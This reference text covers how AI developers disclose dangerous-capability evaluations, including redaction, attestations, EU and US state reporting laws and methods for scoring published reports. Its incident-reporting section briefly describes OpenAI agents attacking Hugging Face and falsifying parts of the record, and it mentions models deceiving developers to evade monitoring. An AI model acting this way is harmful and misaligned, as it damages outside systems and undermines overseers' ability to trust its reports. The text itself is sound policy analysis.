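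The same research can be used to argue for and against publishing these details. McCaslin and colleagues cite work which found that single techniques, such as training a model to use tools, could raise its benchmark scores enough to rival those of much larger models. If so, a developer that skipped those techniques could badly underestimate its model, and readers need to know whether it used them. But if a developer found an especially good technique for getting a model to do dangerous biology, publishing it would also give it to attackers.

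Most elicitation is much more ordinary than that. In one STREAM sample answer, which uses invented numbers, extra effort raises a model's score from 47.3% to 63.7%, but additional scaffolding alone raises it only to 52.6%. About two-thirds of the improvement comes from giving the model more room and more tries, which any determined user would think of. The example illustrates why "elicitation" is too broad a category to put in a single tier.

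A sensible division would look like this:

- Publish the ordinary techniques, the number of attempts, the budget, the tools and the hours spent.
- Publish a general description of any extra training, including the type and amount of data.
- Send the training data itself, the most effective biology prompts and any working jailbreaks to an independent reviewer.

STREAM already allows the last of these. A developer may leave out methods that would help attackers undermine safeguards, as long as at least one third party has those methods. Where only sensitive details could show how thorough the elicitation was, the report should include an attestation from someone who has seen them. The Forum's trusted networks could supply these reviewers, so the two schemes are easier to reconcile here than they appear in the table. However, the Forum's brief does not require anyone in those networks to report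 back to the public.

### Claims that a model can't do something

The invented company claims that its model lacks a capability. Some experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum think a developer should disclose more when it makes this kind of claim than when it announces that a model has crossed a threshold.

The brief gives two reasons for publishing more detail when a model is reported to be below the threshold. If the model really can't do the task, its answers should contain little that would help an attacker, so publishing them is less risky. Outsiders also have more to check, because the developer is asking them to accept that a danger is absent. If the model has crossed the threshold, the brief suggests that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only something general, such as the risk level.

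The consequences of a mistake also differ. A developer that wrongly decides a model is dangerous adds unnecessary safeguards, which annoy customers and delay useful work, whereas one that wrongly decides a model is safe may release it without the safeguards it needs. Developers also have a commercial incentive to find their models safe. As the troubleshooting example showed, readers can trust a low score only if they know how the developer ran the test.

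A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability justifies more openness about the method, the model's typical failures and the reasoning, but the hazardous questions should stay private. An answer key that contains a dangerous procedure is equally dangerous whether the model scored 10% or 90%. Methods that failed to get much out of one model may also work on the next.

A publication rule that depends on the results can also reveal them. If a company publishes full details for nine parts of a test and withholds the tenth, readers will guess that the tenth part went badly. The company can avoid this by deciding before the test which details it would publish after each possible result, or by withholding the same items in every report.

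Developers still need to be open after announcing that a model has crossed a threshold, because they will usually want to release it anyway, arguing that its safeguards are strong enough. This is another claim that something can't happen, namely that attackers can't get the dangerous help. Anthropic relied on this kind of argument when it released Mythos 5.1, which it judged to have CB-1 capabilities. The evidence consists of attempts to break the safeguards, and publishing the successful attempts would weaken the protection. Confidential review is most valuable for these claims because it lets reviewers check them without making the evidence public.

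### The case for wide review

Evaluators make mistakes they can't see. Reed and colleagues argue that more detailed public reports would let a wider range of experts contribute and suggest better methods. For example, their explanation for why o1 and o3 tied on virology questions relied on the answer format, which OpenAI had disclosed.

Having more readers helps because nobody knows in advance who will notice a flaw. If each reader independently has a 10% chance of spotting a particular mistake, five readers will find it about 41% of the time and fifty more than 99%. Those readers may include a statistician who knows nothing about viruses but notices that the uncertainty intervals are too narrow.

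Secrecy can also hide a bad test. A developer that withholds its questions, prompts and scoring rule can report a low score without revealing that the questions were irrelevant or that the model had no tools. McCaslin and colleagues compare this with how the drug company Merck handled its painkiller Vioxx. Merck obscured worrying data for five years before the drug left the market, which exposed patients to a serious risk of heart disease.

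But a small panel can recover much of the scrutiny lost by keeping a test private. If each of five chosen specialists has a 30% chance of finding the mistake, at least one will find it about 83% of the time. They can also see the answer key, which the fifty public readers can't. This comparison assumes the specialists have enough time and think independently. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that there are few qualified reviewers and that some have ties to the companies they would review, so the rules on evaluators' independence matter a lot here.

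The case for wide review is therefore strongest for the parts of a report that aren't hazardous, such as sample sizes, scoring rules, baselines, uncertainty intervals and reasoning, where many errors occur. It is weaker for the questions themselves, because one good virologist with full access may find more mistakes than a large number of readers who can't see them.

### The case for caution

A developer can later publish a detail it withheld, but it can't take back one it has published. For this reason, the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* treats every disclosure as irreversible and judges each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause rather than the harm it would typically cause.

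Harmless details can also become dangerous in combination. One report might reveal the stage at which novices usually fail, another the kind of tool that helps models with that stage, and a third the model that uses the tool best. None contains instructions, but someone who read all three would know where AI could help them most. An author who approves each detail separately will miss this combined risk, so reviewers should compare a draft with what the company and others have already published.

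Evaluators should ask what an attacker could do by combining the report with existing public information that they couldn't do with the public information alone. If the evaluator can't identify anything, they should normally publish. A standard error or the number of human graders will nearly always pass this test. Without it, evaluators could justify withholding almost anything, since any fact might turn out to be the missing piece an attacker needs.

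*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposal for how researchers should handle evidence, recommends that a committee consider both how plausible the misuse is and how much harm to expect. If a detail had a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to an attack that kills 100,000 people, the expected harm would be 0.1 deaths, which a committee could weigh against the benefits of better testing. A committee that looked only at the worst case would withhold the detail. But nobody can estimate such a probability with any confidence, so a cautious rule is reasonable for the few items that could contribute to a catastrophe.

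Withholding details can also have permanent effects. If it hides a flaw in a test, and a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model as a result, the developer can't recall them. Caution is still reasonable, but leaving out a doubtful detail is not automatically the safe choice. An evaluator who withholds evidence about a test should make sure that someone else checks the test before the model is released.

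### The H5N1 papers, 2011–2012

Biologists had a similar dispute over bird flu. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Each team had produced a virus, based on H5N1 influenza, that could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work.

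Supporters of full publication argued that scientists who monitored wild viruses needed the details to recognise a dangerous change. Opponents feared that someone would recreate the virus, deliberately or through a laboratory accident. A seemingly obvious compromise was to publish a redacted version and send the rest to people with a good reason to see it. But no system existed for choosing those people and getting the information to them, and nobody could set one up quickly.

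In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the US board reviewed revised versions and changed its advice, supporting full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers appeared within a few months.

The dispute shows that redaction requires an arrangement, made in advance, for sharing the missing details. An AI developer that waits until launch week to decide to "share the details with trusted experts" may well have the same problem. The split vote shows that qualified people can read the same paper and disagree, so a report should record serious dissent about a redaction.

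The dispute doesn't show that full publication was safe. No attack is known to have followed, but that is weak evidence because such attacks are rare, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the journals had published redacted versions. The dispute also doesn't show that AI evaluators should publish everything. The influenza papers described how to make a virus, and the disputed details had a direct use in public health. The answer key to a biology benchmark mainly helps readers check a score, which a few reviewers can do for them. The journals could also hold the papers while others debated them, whereas a company can post its own report at any time.

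### The staged release of GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing passages. OpenAI published a paper about the model and released a small version, but held back the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it worried about uses such as fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

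The delay gave OpenAI and outside researchers time to study how people might misuse the model and how to detect text it had written. It also let OpenAI decide later whether to make a larger release, which would be irreversible. Evaluators can similarly publish a summary first, then more of the method after a developer has fixed a weakness.

But withholding the model had a limited effect once others knew how to build it. In August 2019, two researchers from Brown University released a model of the same size that they had built by following OpenAI's description. A developer that withholds its biology prompts should therefore estimate how long a competent outsider would take to find similar ones, because withholding them will protect very little if it would take only a weekend.

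The GPT-2 release is poor evidence about whether staged release prevents harm. The lack of strong evidence of misuse in 2019 could mean that the delay worked, that the model was too weak to be much use to anyone, or that people misused it without being noticed. The worst outcomes were also much less severe than a pandemic. And OpenAI was staging access to a model, which people can use directly, while an evaluator is deciding how much to say about a test. The precedent supports releasing information in steps, but doesn't show how cautious each step should be.

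### Redacting without making the report useless

A good redaction removes the dangerous part and keeps what readers need to judge the test. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark that tests how much hazardous biological detail models reveal, has a release plan that does this well. The designers will publish descriptions of all 24 core scenarios, prompt templates, the scoring guide, the analysis code and the overall results, with placeholders for restricted names, quantities and procedures. Outsiders could then check the scoring method and analysis without learning what any dangerous answer contained.

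In its redacted sample question, described earlier, STREAM states that the model's answer had four steps in a protocol of about 600 words and three containment procedures in about 450, which shows readers that the task demanded a long technical answer. As another option, ISED suggests writing a synthetic example that resembles the real questions but contains nothing sensitive.

An attestation has to cover the redacted material. STREAM leaves the wording of attestations largely open, so they could vary a great deal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers the least informative option, in which evaluators disclose only that a review took place, for which developer, for what purpose and when. This gives limited assurance and avoids most legal and security risks, but readers don't learn what the evaluators found or whether the developer fixed any problems.

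For the invented virology test, a useful attestation would include much more detail without revealing any questions. The institute might state that it received all 150 questions and the full account of elicitation, checked 40 answers in the key and found two mistakes. At that rate, the whole test probably has seven or eight mistakes, which could move the model's score by up to about five points, too little to close the 21-point gap with the experts. The institute might add that the developer tried only written questions, so the result doesn't cover a model that watches laboratory work on video.

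The reviewer should also be free to disagree. In one of STREAM's sample answers, the fictional developer treats 12 threat scenarios as important evidence but can't report them in detail because of information hazards. Six government specialists review its methods and confirm the risk rating. If they had rejected the rating, readers would have needed to know. An attestation is worth very little if the developer can drop it when it is unfavourable. Before the review begins, the developer should commit to publishing the reviewer's statement whatever it concludes.

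### Recording the decision

Someone also has to decide what to withhold, and the people who ran the test may not be the best choice. They know the material well but may be too protective of it, or too eager to publish. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* would have a committee sign a form for each restriction that covers five things:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
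- how plausible the misuse is, and how much harm to expect
- whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the risk
- how widely others can see the material
- when the committee will reconsider

If a proposed restriction on publishing dual-use details lacks a narrow scope, independent sign-off or a review date, that is a reason to refuse it. The committee would publish a log of what kind of material it had withheld, who had signed off on each restriction and when it would review the decision. Others could then object that a restriction was too broad, that the committee wasn't independent enough, or that the review date had passed.

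The review date is easy to neglect because nobody at the company has much to gain from reopening an old decision. The Forum suggests sharing weaknesses more widely once the developer has fixed them or after a set time, such as 12 months. MLCommons plans to revisit its approach in the next version of its benchmark. It also expects to publish each system's results on child sexual exploitation, because child-safety experts advised that these would help organisations working on the problem. It will publish them only with margins of error, since naming the wrong system as the weakest would be unfair and could mislead those organisations.

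For the invented report, the section on withheld material could be as short as this:

| Withheld | Reason | Who has seen it | Next review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 questions with hazardous answers | Help to attackers | A government institute | Every year |
| 119 other questions | Contamination | The same institute and an academic reviewer | When the test is out of use |
| The topic on which the model did best | Attention to a weakness | The institute | After the next safeguard update |
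| Data used for extra training | Commercial secrecy | An auditor, under a confidentiality agreement | In 12 months |

A developer can also prove later that it hasn't altered the withheld material. *Evaluation Cards* asks whether a report uses cryptographic commitments, which make this possible. The developer runs the withheld file through a public formula that produces a short code, called a hash, and prints the hash in its report. Changing one letter of the file would produce a different hash, so a regulator or reviewer who later receives the file can run the same formula and check that the hashes match. If the file is short or predictable, the developer should first add a long string of random characters, because otherwise someone could guess the contents and test each guess against the hash. The hash doesn't show that the test was any good, but it stops the developer from secretly replacing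 a weak test with a better one after people start asking questions.

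## What laws and commitments oblige developers to report

Most of the standards described so far are voluntary, but developers of the most advanced models now also have legal duties to report. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, developers who follow the official code of practice send a regulator a detailed account of their tests, but the public may never see most of that account. The three states require public reports, which only have to summarise the tests.

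### Who has to report

The state laws share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

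Most of the duties fall on large developers. A smaller frontier developer must also publish a transparency report for each new model, but the report doesn't have to mention safety tests. It needs only seven basic items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, its languages, its kinds of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions.

The EU duties apply to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. Providers can show that they comply by following the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing the Code is optional and that providers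 may show compliance in other ways. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

The table covers large developers in the three states and signatories of the EU Code. The EU penalty comes from the AI Act itself.

| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Required contents | Model Report with the case for accepting the risk, all relevant test results, methods and safeguards | The seven basic items, plus summaries of risk assessments, their results, outside evaluators' involvement and other steps taken under the developer's framework | As California | As California, plus an annual audit report |
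| When | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | At or before release | At or before release | At or before release; audit findings within 30 days of receipt |
| Public | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The whole transparency report | The whole transparency report | The transparency report, an audit summary and a redacted audit report |
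| Confidential | The full Model Report and incident reports, to the EU's AI Office | Incident reports and regular summaries of risks from internal use, to the Office of Emergency Services | The same, to the Department of Financial Services | The same, to the state's emergency management agency |
| Permitted redactions | For the AI Office, only what national security law requires; for the public, details that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or to obey another law | As California | As California |
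| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Dates | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 for new models and from 2027 for older ones | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027; audits from January 2028 |

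New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Lawyers' summaries give different dates for the Illinois act. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) gives only January 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives January 2027 for the act as a whole, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* adds that only the audits are delayed until 2028. The engrossed bill, which preceded the version the governor signed in July 2026, also gives developers until 2028 to publish their safety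 frameworks.

### The EU Model Report

The Model Report matches the outline earlier in this reference more closely than any of the state reports do. For every evaluation relevant to a systemic risk, signatories must give the results and describe the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and how the scores compare with human baselines where these apply. They must also describe the access, time and other resources that internal and external evaluators had.

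The developer must justify its conclusion that the risk is acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. These resemble the falsification conditions in STREAM. The developer must update the report if one of those conditions occurs and, with a few exceptions, at least every six months for its most capable models. Each update needs a version number and an account of what changed and why.

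Signatories must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection prevents developers from showing only flattering examples, but five is a small number. If the grader marked one answer in 20 wrongly, five random samples would have only about a 23% chance of including an error. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 60 would raise the chance to about 95%.

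A developer that needs more time can send the full report up to 15 business days after launch if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer promptly supplies an interim report with its reasons for launching. The delay may be harmless for a small update, but for a major release the regulator could receive the test methods three weeks after the public receives the model.

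### Three tests of rigour

Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary defines each one and gives examples of how to show it.

- Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free of methodological flaws that could undermine them. Evidence could include a large enough sample, calculations of statistical power, checks for contamination and graders who don't know whose answers they are marking.
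- External validity means that the results are a suitable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A developer might document how the test environment differs from real use.
- Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code, methods and conditions.

The fictional troubleshooting test could have internal validity and reproducibility but lack external validity, because its multiple-choice questions differ from real laboratory work.

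European Commission rules let a developer show reproducibility by securely giving the AI Office enough of its data, code and methods. A test can therefore count as reproducible under the Code even if only the developer and the regulator can rerun it. The glossary's examples are also optional, so two developers could offer very different evidence that their tests are rigorous.

Appendix 3 sets firmer requirements for elicitation and outside review. Evaluators must match the skill of the attackers in the relevant risk scenario, and qualified outside evaluators must take part unless the developer can't find any or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate time for most evaluations, but does not require it. Some outside evaluators have had far less time.

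To use the exemption for similarly safe models, a developer must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. A developer could therefore qualify simply because its test was too small to detect an improvement. The Code does require a wide safety margin for measurement error, and the AI Office should insist on seeing how the developer calculated it.

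### A summary without a method

The state laws don't require developers to describe their tests this way. Suppose the fictional developer writes this in its California transparency report: "We assessed whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. It performed below our threshold. One outside evaluator took part, and we applied the safeguards in our framework."

Those three sentences touch on all four of the required summaries. SB 53 doesn't define how long or detailed a summary must be, so the state might object, but the law doesn't require the developer to give the score, the threshold, the number of questions or the version of the model. A reader couldn't discover that many of the questions had little to do with the threat. The AI Office could learn this from a Model Report, in which the developer would have to describe the tasks and supply sample answers.

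The same gap exists in all three states. New York requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle catastrophic risks, while California requires only a description, but both provisions concern the company's general safety framework, not the tests of a particular model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version, requires the summaries to be machine-readable so that people can verify claims about models more easily, but this doesn't help if a summary leaves out the evidence.

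The law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives some protection against deceptive summaries. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that honestly trusts a weak test could report the result without breaking the law.

When a developer redacts a document it publishes under these laws, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This is good practice, but it doesn't cover information the developer never put in the document, so a developer that writes a very short summary doesn't have to explain what is missing.

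Many developers publish far more than the states require, and a system card that contains the required items satisfies the law. California encourages but does not require disclosures that match or exceed industry best practices. A company could therefore cut most of a 212-page report and still comply.

The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act lets the office in charge consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could close the gap by requiring developers to report, for example, the number of questions, the model version, the safeguards in use, the uncertainty and the threshold for each test behind a risk claim. In the EU, the regulator receives the method, but outside experts may get only a high-level summary. Publishing the harmless parts of each Model Report would let more people look for mistakes.

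### Audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. From 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law. Cooley notes that neither California nor New York requires this.

Under the engrossed bill, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. Auditors get unredacted copies of the documents the developer has published under the law, plus whatever else is reasonably necessary, though the developer can make them read sensitive material on its premises and restrict their notes. Their report has to cover:

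- whether the developer substantially complied, and any material departures from the rules
- the developer's internal controls and the senior staff responsible for them
- the people who carried out the audit and any conflicts of interest they had
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditors reviewed

This is much more than most outside evaluators have disclosed about their own work. But a developer can pass a compliance audit with a poor biology test. Large developers must follow their own frameworks, so an auditor could find that a company had skipped a test it promised to run. If the framework promised only "appropriate evaluations", the auditor would have much less to check.

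Cooley also warns developers that audit findings could become evidence in investigations or lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege. This ordinary legal advice gives companies a reason to keep candid assessments of their weaknesses out of documents that auditors will read.

### Reporting incidents

All three states define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. It also covers loss of control or unauthorised access to model weights if somebody dies or is injured. The only other category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

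The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents caused no known deaths or injuries, so it would probably qualify only under the category for deception. The agents did falsify parts of the record, but that category excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out, and lawyers could argue about whether the hacking test was one. The state would also have to consider whether the deception showed an increased risk of catastrophe.

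The EU Code is clearer about this kind of event, giving signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that their model caused or helped to cause, including a cyberattack. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

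The public won't see most of these reports. The states exempt them from public records laws and will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Detailed public investigations like the one by METR and Redwood will therefore still depend largely on a company's cooperation.

### Voluntary commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they applied them. They made exceptions for information that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive details out of proportion to the public benefit. They also agreed to report their models' capabilities and limitations, but set no deadline for reporting them after a launch.

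Some companies go further in their own policies. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic publishes the regular risk reports described at the start of this reference. But companies can also weaken these policies. Semafor reported that in the same revision, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

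A voluntary promise can become enforceable if a large developer includes it in the safety framework it publishes under state law. California can penalise a developer that fails to follow its framework. The developer may change the framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. A promise made only in a separate policy or blog post isn't enforceable in this way, so it helps to check which document contains it.

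On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

### Grok 4's late model card

xAI released Grok 4, then its most advanced model, on 9 July 2025 without a model card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company publicly, as TechCrunch reported that month. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders couldn't see the results. xAI published a card dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

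People could use the model throughout those six weeks. The late card was still useful to researchers and customers, but it came too late to help anyone judge the decision to release. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, but it could argue that it had met them by reporting eventually. Google had a similar delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring.

The law would not have forced xAI to publish sooner, because California had not yet enacted SB 53 and the EU duties began 24 days after the launch. The Society for Computers and Law's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains that the AI Office cannot enforce the rules against models already on the market until 2027.

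A developer that did the same thing in California today would break the law on launch day if its model passed the computing threshold. The law requires developers of such models to publish the seven basic items, and large developers must also publish summaries of catastrophic risk. It does not require a card as detailed as the ones researchers were asking for.

### Who can enforce the duties

As of October 2026, only the EU and California can act on a missing report under these laws. In California, only the attorney general can seek the penalties, and only from large developers. New York's law also gives the public no right to sue, so an outside researcher who notices a missing report can complain but can't take the company to court.

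Possible fines are much larger in the EU than in California. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and trivial for the largest developers. In the EU, a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. A California developer might still publish on time to avoid a public lawsuit, but the fine alone gives it little reason to delay a profitable launch.

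Enforcement also depends on somebody noticing the violation. A missing report is easy to spot, but a summary that omits an alarming test may look complete. Staff who assess safety risks are the most likely to know about an omission, and California bars developers from retaliating against them for reporting suspected violations to the attorney general. It also requires large developers to give these staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

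## Scoring published reports against a standard

A report can be published on time and comply with the law but still omit most of what a reader needs to judge it. Scoring it against a standard shows what is missing. The method below uses STREAM's 28 criteria, but it would work with any set of criteria that distinguishes a minimum answer from a full one.

### How to score a report

Take one test from the report and cross out the criteria that can't apply to it. Then grade each of the others on the scale that McCaslin and colleagues propose:

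- 1 point if the report contains the whole minimum requirement and all or most of what full credit adds
- half a point if it contains the whole minimum but too little of the rest
- 0 if any part of the minimum is missing

Scorers should note the sentence or table behind each grade, because this makes disagreements much easier to settle. A sensitive detail counts as present if the report includes an attestation for it. Scorers grade the five interpretation criteria once for the whole report.

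A second person then scores the same test without seeing the first set of grades. The two record how often they agreed, discuss the grades that differ, and bring in a third person if they can't settle one. They then send the draft to the developer, which may know of a footnote they both missed. A grade should change only if the information was already in the report. Any new information the developer supplies belongs in a new version of the report, with a new score.

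The second reader and the developer's response both matter because people overlook things in long documents. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 AI companies on 100 items. For six companies, they searched public documents themselves and had an AI agent do the same. On average per company, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 items and missed information they had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material, so the researchers still had to check everything it found.

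Some projects automate the grading too. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) has three language models label each part of a model's documentation as detailed, mentioned or absent, and uses the majority label. If each grader were wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes were independent, two or more would be wrong less than 3% of the time. But language models may well make the same mistakes, so a person should check a sample.

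### A worked example

Suppose a developer reports on the fictional troubleshooting test used earlier, which has 100 multiple-choice questions and a human baseline. Of the 28 criteria, 20 apply to this kind of test.

| Category | What the report gives | What it leaves out | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | The attacker, the capability, and a 60% rule-out threshold with the reason for it | The test's limits; a sample question | 1.5 of 3 |
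| Test construction | The number of questions, their format and the scoring rule | Who wrote and checked the answer key | 2 of 3 |
| Elicitation | The exact version, which is also the released one; safeguards on, with no attempt to get past them | Why nobody tried; prompts and tools | 1.5 of 3 |
| Model performance | Average and best scores, a 95% range and the number of runs | Results under other conditions | 2 of 3 |
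| Human baseline | The number of undergraduates, their qualifications, their average with a range, and their pay | How the developer recruited them; the time and tools they had | 1.5 of 3 |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, the decision, and the two weeks that staff had to consider the results | How much the test counted; what would have changed the conclusion; a forecast; any disagreements | 1.5 of 5 |
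| Total | | | 10 of 20 |

The developer reported the undergraduates' pay but gets no credit for it, because the report omits both the time and the tools they had, which are the minimum for that criterion. Pay counts only toward full credit.

The two scorers disagreed about whether the report states what would have changed its conclusion. One gave half a point because the 60% threshold seemed to imply an answer. The other gave 0 because the report never explains what the developer would have concluded from a higher score. They settled on 0, since this developer treats a high score as only minor evidence of danger. Their draft total was 9.5, which rose to 10 after the developer pointed out that an appendix gives the number of runs.

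The report earned 50% of the points, met 60% of the criteria at least partly (12 of 20), and fully met 40% (eight of 20). Any of these figures could summarise the result, so anyone comparing two studies needs to check which one each study uses. McCaslin and colleagues are stricter, and consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion. They still award half points to recognise honest but incomplete efforts.

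### Why a high total doesn't mean a safe model

Suppose the same developer fills every gap in its report and gets 20 out of 20. The revised report might disclose that the model scored 85%, that red-teamers easily got past its safeguards, and that the company released it anyway. The score measures how complete the report is, so a report on a dangerous model can still get full marks.

The total also gives every criterion the same weight. A report that omits how the developer recruited its undergraduates loses half a point, and so does one that doesn't explain why nobody tried to get past the safeguards. The second omission is much more serious, since the model may have scored 52% only because it refused some questions. Scorers should therefore publish the grade for each criterion and name the omissions that could reverse the conclusion.

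McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that some omissions may not affect a report's score. For example, a report should mention any sign that the people in the baseline weren't trying, but if it mentions none, a scorer can't tell whether there was no such sign or the developer left it out.

Developers can also raise a report's average score by leaving out low-scoring tests. If a report earns 80% for one test and 40% for another, its average is 60%. Leaving out the second test raises the average to 80%, even though readers learn less. A fair comparison between reports has to account for how many tests each report includes and what they cover.

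### Three reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues published a study that applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports had come out between April and June, before the standard existed. The researchers chose companies that had publicly committed to testing for chemical and biological risks, and reports with enough detail to compare. They left out some companies that had published too little or nothing.

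For most tests, two of the three researchers graded independently and wrote a short reason for each grade. All three then met to discuss the grades and settled a few persistent disagreements by majority vote. Because of time constraints, only one person did the initial grading for Gemini. The team sent its draft assessments to the companies and considered any objections before finalising them.

The main result combines the three reports by taking, for each criterion, the best grade that any test in any report achieved. The researchers counted 23 criteria rather than all 28 because some are alternatives, and 23 is the most that would normally apply to a single test. Together, the reports met 16 of the 23 at least partly, eight of them fully. No report met the other seven.

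It would be easy to misquote this as "the reports met 16 of 23 criteria", but individual tests did much worse:

| Report and test | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3, ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3, long biology questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude 4, best result for any test | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best result for any test | 5 of 19 | 26% |

Even these figures are on the high side, because they count a half point as a criterion met. On STREAM's scale, the ProtocolQA test scored between 5.5 and 11 points out of 20.

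The combined result is still a useful guide to what is practical. If one company has published a detail, its competitors can probably publish it too. For its version of the virology test, Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two companies gave human scores but no labelled intervals, so each could have improved its report by including what another had published.

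Google DeepMind gave no human scores for Gemini and compared it only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison is rough because of the mismatch in formats described earlier.

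The researchers highlight three of the items that were missing everywhere:

- A sample question. Anthropic's report included a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge, and without an example readers couldn't tell whether it required planning or just recalling facts.
- A full account of elicitation, as noted earlier.
- Conditions that would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but didn't explain how the results would combine to raise the risk level. OpenAI had set indicative thresholds internally.

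The need to keep dangerous details from attackers may explain some of the missing information on elicitation, but hardly the other two omissions.

The study's three reports can't represent the industry, especially since the researchers picked some of the most detailed ones. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they had an interest in showing that it worked and were likely to share its assumptions about what matters. They concede that reasonable people could give different grades using the same criteria. They published their reasons for each grade, so readers can challenge individual decisions, but a repeat of the exercise by people with no connection to STREAM would be more convincing.

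The results also may not describe reports in 2026, which are often much longer and may have filled some of these gaps. Reed and colleagues thought reporting was already becoming more detailed and recommended scoring newer releases.

### Wider measurements

Other projects cover more companies or models but treat safety in less depth. Two of them have similar names. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposed a short form for summarising a model's test results. *Evaluation Cards*, a separate project from June 2026, includes a public database of results.

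| Project | What it counts | Coverage |
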